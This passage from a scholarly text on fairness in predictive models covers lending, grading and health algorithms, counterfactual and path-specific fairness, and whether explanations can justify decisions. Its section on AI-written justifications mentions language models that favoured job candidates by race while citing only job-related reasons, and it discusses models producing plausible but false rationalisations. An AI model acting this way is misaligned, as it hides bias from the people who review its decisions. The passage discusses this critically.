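A model may treat a small group according to a relationship that holds only for everyone else. Suppose a lender's training data covers 950 people with ordinary jobs and 50 seasonal workers. Of the people with ordinary jobs, 190 have had gaps in employment, and 38 of those 190 (20%) defaulted. Of the seasonal workers, 40 have had gaps, and only 2 of those 40 (5%) defaulted, because gaps are a normal part of their work. A model that uses gaps but not the type of work will estimate a 17% risk of default (40 in 230) for everyone with a gap, which is more than three times the actual rate for seasonal workers with gaps.

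An explanation would show that the model treats gaps in employment as raising the risk of default, which they do for most people. Dividing the data by type of work would be of limited help, because with 2 defaults among 40 seasonal workers, their underlying default rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Only more data on seasonal workers would narrow that range.

Sometimes the data doesn't record which group people belong to. American law bars many lenders from collecting applicants' race and sex. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited an online lending platform whose model used neither. They had every input the platform used, which is more than most auditors get, and the repayment records for 79,251 loans from 2019. They inferred gender from names, and race from names and location.

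They compared the profit on loans to different groups, because default rates can differ even when a lender misjudges nobody. If a lender correctly approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%, most approved people in one group might have a risk of 2% and most in another a risk of 8%. The second group will then default more often. But if the lender also sets interest rates to match the risk, it should earn about the same return on both groups. The platform earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Risk aversion didn't explain the gaps, because the platform had aimed for relatively high returns from men and Black borrowers.

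The pattern suggests that women paid too much for their level of risk and Black borrowers paid relatively little. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same inputs, without race or gender. The substitute overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, though American lending law forbids using them. The audit covers only loans that the platform made, so it provides little evidence about the people the platform refused.

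A faithful explanation of the platform's model would have listed thousands of inputs, or the most important few, without mentioning gender. It couldn't have shown that women were a lower risk than men with the same inputs, because that is a fact about borrowers, which the audit found in the repayment records.

Errors in the inputs can be easier to find. Jacobs and Wallach describe the British benefits system Universal Credit, which reduces payments as earnings rise. According to Human Rights Watch, the system added up wages over a one-month period that began when a person applied. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and 29 April could receive both payments in the same period. The system then calculated their monthly wage as £2,000 and cut their benefit.

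The rule that higher earnings mean lower benefits was correct, and an explanation of it would have been correct too. But the fault could have been found without new data about claimants. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers only had to check whether a claimant's measured income changed with the start date of the period. Inspecting the system would therefore have helped, as long as the inspection covered how the system calculated its inputs.

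### Accurate records of an unequal history

In summer 2020, the pandemic prevented students in England from sitting their A-level exams, which decide university places. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that adjusted predicted grades to fit each school's past results. A very good student at a school with weak past results could therefore get a lower grade than they deserved. According to Wachter and colleagues, this disproportionately affected poorer and ethnic minority students. After public protest, officials raised grades in line with teachers' predictions.

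Wachter and colleagues separate two problems. The first was a technical fault: a student's grade could be capped because of other students' results. Using teachers' predictions removed that fault. The second problem was that the schools' past results, though real, reflected unequal access to good teaching, tutoring and help at home. An algorithm that predicted every student's grade perfectly would have reproduced that inequality.

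In such a case, the explanation accurately describes a relationship that the model learned and that holds among the people. Inspecting the model more closely or measuring the same facts more carefully would not reveal anything wrong. Finding the problem requires knowing how the differences between people came about.

Many fairness tests don't detect this kind of inequality either. Wachter and colleagues call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a perfect predictor always satisfies it. They put 13 of 20 metrics from a 2018 review in this class, including equalized odds, equal opportunity and calibration. Suppose, as in the lending example, that 84% of group 1 and 69% of group 2 would repay. A lender that could predict this perfectly would approve only the people who would repay, and all of them. Its error rates would be zero in both groups, but its approval rate would still be 15 percentage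 points higher for group 1. Testing for demographic parity would reveal this gap, whatever its cause.

Preserving an existing inequality in predictions is not always harmful. If past injustice has made one group sicker, a hospital that predicts illness accurately will give that group more help. The model that Obermeyer and colleagues trained on chronic conditions selected a group that was 26.7% Black from a population that was about 12% Black. Equal selection rates would have taken places away from Black patients. With loans, accurate predictions have the opposite effect, because lenders refuse people who are poorer for historical reasons. How people use a prediction therefore matters, as well as where the inequality came from. Wachter and colleagues also accept that the alternative metrics can do harm when people apply them blindly.

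### Which data faults explanations expose

Defenders of explanation can reply that explanations have exposed many faults in data, as they did with the asthma rule and the snow behind the wolves. In both cases, the fault was visible in a learned relationship, and the reader knew enough to recognise the relationship as wrong.

LendingClub's records contain another fault of this kind. According to *Hidden Tails*, the file for rejected applications has a credit score, while the file for issued loans has only the midpoint of a range of scores. The rejected file also has the amount the applicant requested, while the issued file has the amount lent, which LendingClub sometimes reduced. A flexible model trained to predict which applications succeeded could learn that scores equal to these midpoints nearly always belong to successful applicants. A plot of its predictions against the score would then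 have spikes at the midpoints, which would make even someone who knows little about credit suspect the data.

A wrong target usually leaves no such sign, because the relationships it produces look sensible. In the health algorithm, past illness and past spending would both have raised the score, as expected. Obermeyer and colleagues found the algorithm's disparity by comparing scores with health records, and traced it to the target without needing a description of how the algorithm weighed its inputs. They still stress the value of access, writing that without an algorithm's training data, objective and method, researchers can only guess at the causes of a disparity.

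The US Justice Department and other agencies make a similar distinction in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which lists unrepresentative or historically biased data and opaque models as separate sources of discrimination. A developer who makes a model readable addresses the opacity but may leave the data unchanged.

Documenting the data is an easy way to reveal some of the remaining faults. If a developer writes that the target is next year's total medical cost, or that outcomes exist for 53,367 of 390,644 applicants, a reader knows what to worry about. But to find out how much harm the fault does, someone has to collect better measures of need for at least a sample of patients, approve some applicants as a trial, or gather more data on a small group.

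The best result from changing the target comes from the health algorithm. Its manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested keeping the inputs and training method but replacing the target with an index that combined health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That figure may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the health part of the new target was probably based on chronic conditions too. If doctors diagnose fewer of Black patients' illnesses, both algorithms would underestimate their need, and this comparison wouldn't show it.

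Training data can accurately record an unequal history, and a better target or a larger sample can't remove that inequality. For example, two applicants' files may both correctly list three years of credit history, one because she avoided debt and the other because lenders had refused her for a decade.

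## What causal analysis adds

Those two applicants would get the same score for their histories, and the same explanation of it. To tell them apart, a lender would have to know why each history is short. More generally, the lender would have to know why people have the inputs they have, and why those inputs are correlated with repayment. This is easy to confuse with another causal question, which is what the model would output if someone changed an input. Anyone who can run the model can answer that question, and many explanation methods do, but running the model can't explain where the inputs come from or why they are correlated with repayment, as the asthma rule showed.

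### Effects inside and outside the model

Researchers often draw their view of what causes what in the world as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each thing it directly affects. They then use equations to specify how large each effect is.

Suppose a country has two language groups. Let A be 1 for people who speak the majority language at home and 0 for everyone else, X the length of a person's credit history in years, and U everything else that affects X. Lenders accept majority speakers sooner, which gives them two extra years of history. One lender's scoring model uses both X and A:

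X = 2A + U

prediction = 3X + A

The graph has arrows from A and U to X, from X to the prediction, and from A straight to the prediction.

An exact explanation of the model assigns a weight of 3 to each year of credit history and 1 to language. Substituting the equation for X into the prediction gives 7A + 3U. So speaking the majority language has a direct effect of 1 point, an indirect effect of 6 points through credit history, and a total effect of 7 points.

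A minority speaker with U = 5 has five years of history and a score of 15. If an auditor changes only the language entry on the form, the score becomes 16. If the same person had been a majority speaker all along, the history would be seven years and the score 22. The explanation correctly predicts the change to 16, but it can't predict the change to 22 because the equation for X describes how other lenders behave and isn't part of the model.

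### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this second kind of change into the criterion of counterfactual fairness, which requires the prediction to stay the same:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the prediction, and A←a′ means setting the protected attribute to a′. Both sides describe the same person, whose actual inputs are x and a. The calculation has three steps:

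1. Infer U from what is known about the person. In the example, X = 5 and A = 0, so U = 5.
2. Set A to the other value.
3. Recompute X and then the prediction, keeping U the same.

The lender's model fails because the score rises from 15 to 22. Deleting language leaves 3X, which also fails because the score still rises, from 15 to 21. The rule 3X − 6A passes because it equals 3U, which gives this person 15 in either group. An explanation of that rule would show a large negative weight on speaking the majority language, and a reviewer who wanted zero weight on the protected attribute would reject the rule in favour of 3X.

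Kusner and colleagues give a similar example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race will overcharge members of that race. In a linear version of the example, an ordinary regression is counterfactually fair if it includes race but not if it leaves race out.

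Counterfactual fairness can also detect inequality that accurate records preserve. If prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of a group, some members will default on loans because they have no job. A lender that predicted defaults perfectly would satisfy equalized odds but fail counterfactual fairness, because some of those people would have repaid had they belonged to another group.

The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only facts that the protected attribute doesn't affect, but there may be none. Kusner and colleagues faced this problem when predicting first-year grades with data on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They believed that race and sex affect both college grades and entrance exam scores, so they built two models from quantities they had to estimate. One used the part of each student's grades and scores that race and sex didn't account for. The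 other used an unobserved "knowledge" that they assumed affects all the grades and scores.

| Model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Grades, exam scores, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Grades and exam scores only | 0.894 |
| What race and sex don't account for in grades and scores | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Making predictions fair in this sense raised the typical error by 5% to 6%. The team also checked the two ordinary models by simulating students with a different race or sex. Predictions changed with race but hardly at all with sex. The team used its assumed graph to simulate the students, so the check could not reveal a mistake in the graph.

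### Allowing some paths and not others

Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of the protected attribute, direct or indirect. This may be too strict. An employer might think it acceptable to prefer applicants with more experience, even if men have more of it on average.

Path-specific criteria let people judge separately whether each causal path from a protected attribute to a decision is fair. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, defines a resolving variable as an input that the protected attribute affects but whose influence on the decision people accept. Unresolved discrimination is any effect of the protected attribute that reaches the decision without passing through a resolving variable. Silvia Chiappa's path-specific counterfactual fairness (2019) applies the same idea to individuals. It requires a person's prediction to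 stay the same when the protected attribute is changed along the unfair paths only. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes this as keeping only the effects that travel along paths "deemed 'fair'".

For example, let A be 1 for men, E an applicant's experience and X their last salary, and suppose an employer scores applicants by salary:

E = A + V

X = 2A + E + U

score = 3X

V and U cover everything else that affects experience and salary. Being a man adds 9 points. Of these, 3 come through experience, which the employer accepts, and 6 come from men being paid more for the same experience. If the employer can't use sex in the score, the only way to remove the 6 points is to ignore salary, which also removes the 3 acceptable points. With sex included, the score 3X − 6A removes the 6 and keeps the 3. Kilbertus and colleagues show that this holds generally in such linear cases, which is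 another reason a rule that leaves out the protected attribute can be harder to make fair.

They also define proxy discrimination, with "proxy" in a narrower sense than usual. It is an input that the protected attribute affects and that people don't accept as a ground for the decision. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) mentions an input about the game Candy Crush, which would be in a model only as a way to guess someone's sex. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives the condition as

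P(Ŷ | do(R = r)) = P(Ŷ | do(R = r′))

where R is the proxy and "do" means that someone sets its value from outside instead of observing it. If the proxy affects no other input, an ordinary explanation is enough to test this, because changing the entry and rerunning the model is exactly what the condition describes. But the auditor has to know the graph to decide that playing the game is a proxy and that experience isn't.

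### Splitting an observed gap

Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim, who work on causal fairness analysis, start from a gap that anyone can observe, such as a difference in average scores, and split it into three parts:

observed gap = direct effect + indirect effect + spurious effect

The spurious part comes from things that influence both the protected attribute and the prediction. In the language example, suppose that the region where people grow up also matters. Majority speakers more often come from a region with many bank branches, which adds another year to their average history. Their average score is then 10 points higher than that of minority speakers:

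- 1 point comes from the language entry in the model.
- 6 points come from the two years that lenders' preferences add.
- 3 points come from the extra year due to bank branches, which has nothing to do with anyone's language.

In a linear model, the parts add up. When causes interact, the size of each part can depend on which group the calculation starts from, and Plečko and Bareinboim's general formula specifies the starting group for each part.

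The split is useful because each part has a different remedy. The lender can remove 1 point by deleting an entry. Another 6 points would disappear if other lenders stopped preferring majority speakers, and the remaining 3 would disappear if minority regions got more branches. Neither the model's weights nor the 10-point gap would show this split.

### The Berkeley admissions

The best-known decomposition of this kind concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Peter Bickel and two colleagues analysed in 1975. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount the figures in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, the gap disappeared, and some departments accepted women at slightly higher rates than men. Women had more often applied to departments with many applicants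 for each place.

A simplified university with two departments shows how this can happen:

| | Share of applicants admitted | Men who apply there | Women who apply there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less crowded department | 60% | 60% | 37.5% |
| More crowded department | 20% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Whole university | | 44% admitted | 35% admitted |

Each department treats men and women the same, so the direct effect of sex is zero. The whole 9-point gap arises through applicants' choice of department. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, equates the direct effect with intentional discrimination. By that standard, the admissions committees did not intentionally discriminate.

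The causal graph can't show whether the rest of the gap is fair. Women may have preferred the subjects taught in crowded departments, their schools may have discouraged them from mathematics, or the university may have paid for fewer places in subjects that attracted women. In all three cases, the graph has the same arrows, from sex to department to admission, and that path accounts for the same 9 points of the gap. A model trained on these records would use department and ignore sex, and its explanation would be the same whichever case was true.

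Adding more detail to the graph, such as an arrow from schooling to the choice of department, would help identify who could close the gap. In the simplified university, adding enough places for both departments to admit 60% of applicants would close it completely, while asking the committees to be kinder to women would be the wrong remedy. But people still have to decide which paths are acceptable, for reasons that aren't in the graph.

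### What one has to assume

The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) notes that path-specific methods assume a known causal graph. These methods therefore need more than data, because different graphs can fit the same records and give opposite verdicts on fairness.

In the language example, suppose that everyone in the north speaks the majority language, everyone in the south speaks the minority one, and northerners have credit histories two years longer. This gap may exist because lenders prefer majority speakers, or because the north has more bank branches, which help people whatever language they speak. Since region and language always coincide, the records would be the same under either explanation. If lenders' preferences explain the gap, language has an effect of 6 points under the rule 3X, so the rule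 is counterfactually unfair. If bank branches explain it, the rule is counterfactually fair, because changing someone's language would change nothing. Data on a few minority speakers who grew up in the north would help to show which explanation is right, if such people existed and were otherwise like their neighbours.

This example also bears on a dispute about what the criterion adds. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every counterfactually fair rule satisfies demographic parity, and that any rule satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair. In the same paper, two simple benchmark algorithms were fairer, more accurate and more efficient than three existing counterfactual fairness algorithms on several datasets. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024)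 disputes this equivalence.

If bank branches explain the longer histories, the rule 3X is counterfactually fair with respect to language, yet majority speakers score 6 points higher on average. The two criteria are therefore equivalent only if nothing influences both the protected attribute and the inputs. Kusner and colleagues recommend also protecting the causes of a protected attribute, so they would probably protect region too, and 3X would then fail both criteria.

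Even if the arrows are right, an unmeasured common cause can make the result wrong. A fuller graph of the Berkeley case in Pearl's textbook includes applicants' aptitude, which nobody recorded. Suppose half of the men who apply to a mathematics department are very able, compared with 80% of the women, because discouragement at school mostly deterred the less able women. The committee admits 60% of the very able men and 48% of the very able women. Among the other applicants, it admits 20% of the men and 8% of the women. It therefore admits 40% of each sex, and an analyst without data on aptitude would find no direct effect of sex, even though women are 12 percentage points less likely to get in than equally able men.

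Counterfactual fairness also needs an assumption about how each person would respond to a change in the protected attribute. Suppose half the men and half the women have steady jobs, and a lender approves those who do and rejects the rest. Employers might ignore sex, in which case changing a person's sex would affect neither their job status nor the lender's decision. Or employers might hire only men in half the towns and only women in the other half, in which case changing a person's sex would reverse both.

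If nobody records which employers are nearby, the two countries produce the same data. Even if sex could be assigned at random in an experiment, employment would be 50% in both groups. But the lender's rule is counterfactually fair to everyone in one country and to nobody in the other. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and they treat whatever can't be tested as conjecture, open to revision. They also mention a method for making a model approximately fair under several competing graphs at once, which is a sensible precaution when experts disagree.

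### Causal ideas in feature attribution

Some researchers have tried to build counterfactuals into attributions, since attributions depend on assumptions about causes. Popoola and Sheppard describe a 2025 method, EDiff, that trains a model so that a person's attributions stay the same when only the group entry changes.

With the model 3X + A, switching the language entry changes language's attribution by 1 and leaves credit history's attribution unchanged. EDiff would therefore capture only 1 of the 7 points by which language affects the score. It would detect no problem with the rule 3X, although language affects that score by 6 points if lenders prefer majority speakers. Popoola and Sheppard make the same criticism more generally, arguing that such a switch may not represent a real causal change if it leaves out the effects on other inputs.

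Their own method, GCIG, published in 2026, compares attributions measured from the average member of each group, among people with the same outcome. For a linear model, the penalty during training is

‖w ⊙ (b₁ − b₀)‖²

where w holds the weights and b₁ and b₀ the two groups' average inputs. In words, one multiplies each weight by the difference between the groups on that input, squares the results and adds them up. Suppose the groups differ by two years of history among people with the same outcome, and by 1 on the language entry. These are the penalties for the three rules, alongside the total effect of language if lenders' preferences explain the two years:

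| Rule | Penalty | Total effect of language |
|---|---|---|
| 3X + A | 6² + 1² = 37 | 7 |
| 3X | 6² = 36 | 6 |
| 3X − 6A | 6² + (−6)² = 72 | 0 |

The counterfactually fair rule gets the largest penalty because the method squares each contribution, which keeps the two from cancelling. The penalties would also stay the same if bank branches explained the longer histories. This may be acceptable to someone who wants a model to weigh inputs evenly, but an auditor shouldn't report a low penalty as evidence of counterfactual fairness.

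### Whether race or sex is a separate cause

All these methods assume that one could change the protected attribute, at least hypothetically, while the rest of the graph stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this isn't true of race and sex. They dispute modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a graph is a separate mechanism that one could alter without disturbing the others.

They start with religion. A graph might have an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and another to "believes the Pope is infallible". Modularity implies that if every Catholic replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue, being Catholic would still mean what it means now and have all its other effects. This is implausible because such practices and beliefs partly constitute Catholicism, much as two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom constitute a water molecule rather than causing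 it.

They say the same of sex. Being a woman in a given society consists partly in how other people treat women, including which subjects women are encouraged to study. If so, the Berkeley graph wrongly shows sex as a separate cause of department choice. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, an earlier article by Kohler-Hausmann, argues that the objection would hold even if we had a perfect way to switch someone's race.

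Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also see little moral justification for separating the direct effect of sex from its indirect effects, because the direct effect is objectionable partly due to the social pattern that the graph counts as indirect. Suppose an admissions officer dislikes attached earlobes and rejects people who have them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't discrimination in the sense that rejecting women is. It would be in a society that steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as inferior. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also doubt that we can judge whether a committee is fair in the actual world from how it would treat women in a world where both sexes applied to mathematics at the same rate.

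Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing theories of race. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If social relations make race what it is, one can't change a person's race and leave everything else the same. The method seems to fit only the theory that race is a biological trait, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They add that a claim such as "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have got the loan" is vague until someone specifies which imagined Nora to compare her with.

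Kasirzadeh and Smart are less accurate when they write that counterfactual fairness keeps a person's other features the same. Kusner and colleagues hold fixed only what the protected attribute doesn't affect, so credit history changes in the language example. But the objection still applies, because one still has to separate the attribute from its effects. Kasirzadeh and Smart want developers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and what they kept fixed and why, but they don't ask researchers to give up counterfactuals altogether.

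Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They regard changing someone's race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together aren't. Researchers already make one such change when they swap names on job applications, which alters how employers perceive an applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people don't agree on what the perception of race is either.

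Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, gives a better defence of these experiments. Swapping a name changes a signal of race without changing the applicant's race. The test works if the name signals race to employers and nothing else that matters to them. Weinberger compares race with the authenticity of a painting. Society decides that authentic paintings are worth more, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but one can still test whether authenticity affects the price by labelling an original as a forgery and asking for bids. One study of traffic stops didn't need to alter the signal, because it compared stops by day with stops at night, when police can't easily see a driver's race.

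Weinberger accepts that some cases need more than a causal test. For example, an employer might fire a man for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept the job, which suggests discrimination by sex, but a woman married to a woman would also have been fired, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation. Choosing between these comparisons requires a view of what sex discrimination is and why it is wrong.

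The two sides are closer than they first appear. In a later article, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that empirical tests of discrimination are possible, but that each test relies on theories of what race is and what counts as fair treatment, and that researchers rarely state these theories. The same difficulty affects tests of language models. *Modeling discrimination* cites a 2024 audit by Gaebler and colleagues, who concede that it is hard to define what it would mean to change only a model's perception of an applicant's race.

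The objection matters least for the question that explanations answer. If a lender's model has an entry for language, anyone can change it and rerun the model without a theory of what a language group is. Name swaps need some theory, but Weinberger's conditions are often plausible. The objection is strongest against claims about indirect and total effects, such as the claim that this person would have had seven years of credit history if they had always belonged to another group.

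Some of these claims can be replaced with narrower ones. For example, one can ask how long the refused applicant's credit history would be if lenders hadn't turned her down for ten years, rather than what her file would look like if she had been of another race. The narrower question concerns a practice lenders could have changed, and their records of past applications would provide some evidence for an answer.

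## What would justify using a predictive relationship

Suppose a lender checks those records and learns that the applicant has a short credit history only because other lenders turned her down for ten years. The explanation of the lender's model is faithful, the data is accurate, and people with short histories still default more often than others. None of these facts settles whether the lender may count her history against her, so it still has to decide that.

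### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

Philosophers distinguish reasons that explain an action from reasons that justify it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of a man who fears he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

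In the lender's case, the applicant's short credit history explains her low score. To justify refusing her, a reason has to count in favour of the refusal, for instance that she is unlikely to repay and that lenders may protect themselves against losses. A more detailed description of the model would lengthen the explanation without justifying the refusal. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, make a similar point about counterfactual explanations. If the lender tells her that it would have approved her with two more years of history, it assumes that lenders should judge people by their history, which may be what she disputes.

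Four recent accounts disagree about what a decision-maker has to justify, and to whom.

### Justifying the decision

Babic and colleagues hold that people can trust a reliable model if they can justify its decisions, even if nobody can explain how it reaches them. Doctors don't fully understand how paracetamol works, but they prescribe it because trials have shown that it is safe and effective. An appeals court examines the reasons a trial judge gave without trying to find out what really moved the judge. Understanding a rule also doesn't make it acceptable. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent and otherwise sensible algorithm for allocating organs that lowers patients' chances of getting one by a tenth if they drive a red sports car.

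One of Babic and colleagues' examples suggests that explanation matters more than they allow. In a queue of 100 people waiting for kidneys, the first 50 are older white patients in poor health and the last 50 are young Black patients in good health. This order looks impossible to justify, but they suggest that one could try if coin flips had decided it. A fair draw would produce this split about once in 10²⁹ attempts. Nobody should accept the justification without evidence of how the hospital made the queue, so it depends on an explanation.

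A bolder version of this view would have a second AI model write the justification for the first model's answer. A doctor or banker would judge whether that justification was sound. It wouldn't matter if the first model had reached its answer in some other way, because whether a treatment suits a patient depends on the patient, not on how the model reached its answer.

The main worry is that the second model would write plausible but false rationalisations. Suppose a bank's model requires three years of credit history from majority-language speakers and five from everyone else. A minority speaker with four years is refused on the grounds that less than five years is too short for this loan, while a majority speaker with four years gets the loan on the grounds that three years is enough. Either threshold could be reasonable, depending on how cautious the bank is, so a banker who reads only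 one of these explanations will probably agree with it. The language models that favoured some job candidates by race also gave only job-related reasons.

Defenders of the idea reply that a model's justification for a wrong decision will tend to contain mistakes that an expert can spot. That helps with refusals no sensible bank would make, but neither of these two justifications contains an obvious mistake. Defenders also say that auditors can compare the justifications for similar cases, as people do with human officials, whose minds nobody can read either. Such a comparison would expose the bank, because one justification mentions five years and the other three. It would fail if the justifications said only that one history was "too limited" and the other "sufficient". The auditor would then have to compare the decisions on matched applications, and the justifications would add nothing.

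Babic and colleagues would leave justification to people. They doubt that facts, including facts about what most people believe, are enough for a model to work out which moral principle should take priority. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, also do not count generated texts that merely rationalise an output as justifications. They want the institution to state the norms and values behind its use of the system in a way that invites disagreement. Their example justification, for a planned Austrian system that would have rated jobseekers' chances of finding work, gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm someone.

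### Publishing the design

Loi and colleagues would have an institution publish and defend the design of its algorithm instead of explaining single decisions. It would disclose four things:

- the goals of the algorithm and the moral limits on it
- how the designers translated those goals into something a computer can measure
- how well the algorithm performs by those measures, and on what test data
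- proof that the institution applies the same algorithm to everyone

Their example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor might disclose that it trained the system to make as few errors as possible, because it considers admitting a terrorist exactly as bad as turning away an innocent fan. If one person in a crowd of 50,000 is a terrorist, a system that admits everyone makes one error, so it counts as better than a system that stops the terrorist and two innocent fans, which makes two. A reader could find this fault without knowing how the system recognises a face. Publishing the target of the American health algorithm would likewise have shown readers that it predicted costs and not illness.

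Even a well-designed algorithm will refuse loans to some people who would have repaid them. Loi and colleagues argue that these decisions are still just if the design is justified and the institution applies it consistently. They borrow the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged institutions by their general tendencies and accepted whatever results just institutions produced. A hospital would be inconsistent if it allocated a scarce treatment by lottery but made an exception for the head physician's son. The exception would be arbitrary, and the lottery could not work if everyone who wanted an exception got one.

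However, a model's errors don't fall on people at random, as lottery results do. Someone who loses one lottery may win the next, but a seasonal worker with gaps in employment will get the same mistaken refusal from every lender that trains its model on similar data. It is hard to tell this person that the procedure was fair because it works well for most people. Loi and colleagues could reply that a justified design would limit such errors, but that reply depends on the design being justified, and publishing it doesn't show that it is. They ask only that institutions declare their choices and expose them to criticism, and they accept that an institution can apply a discriminatory rule with perfect consistency.

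### A right to know the rules

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from the premise that people who can't avoid an institution's power need to be able to have a say in its rules, adjust their behaviour to them, and get mistakes corrected. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a secret and complex model to evaluate teachers, and those who lost their jobs because of it couldn't find anyone to explain why.

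Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can dispute them. A causal explanation describes what tends to cause the outcome that the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan, so that people can plan. Neither requires details of how the model reached a particular decision.

The reasons matter because people often can't recognise unfairness from the inputs alone. Some employers check applicants' credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. An applicant who learns only that she was rejected because of her score may not know that the employer was judging her trustworthiness, or that credit scores are a doubtful measure of it. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, heard from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test used by companies that had rejected him. His father,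 a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but most applicants wouldn't have known what to do with the same evidence.

A description of the general rule can be enough to correct individual mistakes. To find people who had received too much in benefits, the Australian government used an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 every fortnight, so benefits paid correctly during the jobless months would look like overpayments. Once people knew the method, they could contest the resulting debts without knowing more about how the algorithm had handled their own case.

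A rule simple enough for most people to understand may not be accurate. Vredenburgh suggests that a simpler model that imitates a complex one can supply the rule. But such a model can hide differences in how the original treats groups, and people may need to contest those differences. Vredenburgh accepts that some processes allow only "somewhat inaccurate" rules. When the stakes are high and an institution is distributing harms or entitlements, the right therefore forbids opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. Vredenburgh also wants experts to help people use what they are told, free of charge, as caseworkers do in welfare offices.

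### Answering to the public

Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that explanations to individuals leave out what citizens most need to know about governments' algorithms. Officials can justify a single decision or the rule behind it, but Pamuk wants them to concentrate on justifying what they chose to optimise, how they trained and tested the model, and how it affects society. They would defend the whole system in public, where citizens can sanction them.

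Counterfactual explanations can increase the state's power. Suppose the state uses an algorithm to estimate the risk to children, and uses counterfactual explanations of its estimates to tell parents what they must change to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them, and they would learn nothing about whether the system was fair.

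Pamuk's best example is the algorithm that set A-level grades in England. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected. Advice on how to earn a higher predicted grade would have been useless to them. The government said it aimed to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, which let the public connect those choices to the students who lost out. The head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department both resigned.

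Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, by contrast, published much of its data and methods for an algorithm that helps decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. Researchers have disagreed about whether the algorithm is biased. According to Pamuk, county officials never publicly defended their goals to the families the algorithm affects most.

This account is weak because it relies on the public. Voters may accept a system that burdens a small or unpopular minority, and Pamuk acknowledges that success depends on critical citizens and effective ways to remove officials. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, agrees that institutions owe explanations to the political community, but also holds their power to fixed standards, such as clear rules, consistent treatment and due process. These would give a minority some protection against the majority.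 Pamuk replies that the A-level algorithm met standards like Lazar's: the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it didn't discriminate by any legally protected category. People objected because it favoured private schools over state schools.

### When a true relationship may be unfair to use

All four accounts specify who should give reasons and what the reasons should cover, but they give much less guidance on which reasons are good enough. Acting on a true relationship might still be unfair on several grounds.

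One ground for objecting to the use of a predictive relationship is irrelevance, as with the red sports car. This objection is easy to accept, but relevance is hard to define. If a fact is relevant whenever it predicts the outcome, then every accurate learned relationship uses relevant facts, and even the car would be relevant if sports-car drivers survived transplants less often. If relevance requires more than prediction, someone has to say what else it requires, and the answer probably won't come from the data.

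Another ground is that people shouldn't lose out because of something they didn't choose. This principle distinguishes the two applicants with three years of credit history, because one chose to avoid debt and lenders had refused the other. But it gives the one who avoided debt the weaker complaint, even though that choice was sensible. Applied strictly, it would also stop hospitals from considering a patient's chance of surviving an operation and employers from preferring talented candidates, since people don't choose their illnesses or most of their talents.

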